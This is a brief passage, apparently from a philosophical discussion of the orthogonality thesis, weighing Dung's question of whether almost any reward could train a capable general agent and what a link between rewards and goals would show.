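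Agents that clearly pursue the same end in many different settings would provide better evidence. Dung regards it as an open question whether engineers could use almost any reward to train an agent to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only certain rewards produced such an agent, intelligence and final goals would be connected. But that connection would limit which intelligent agents could be created, without showing that any of them had learned that its goal was pointless.
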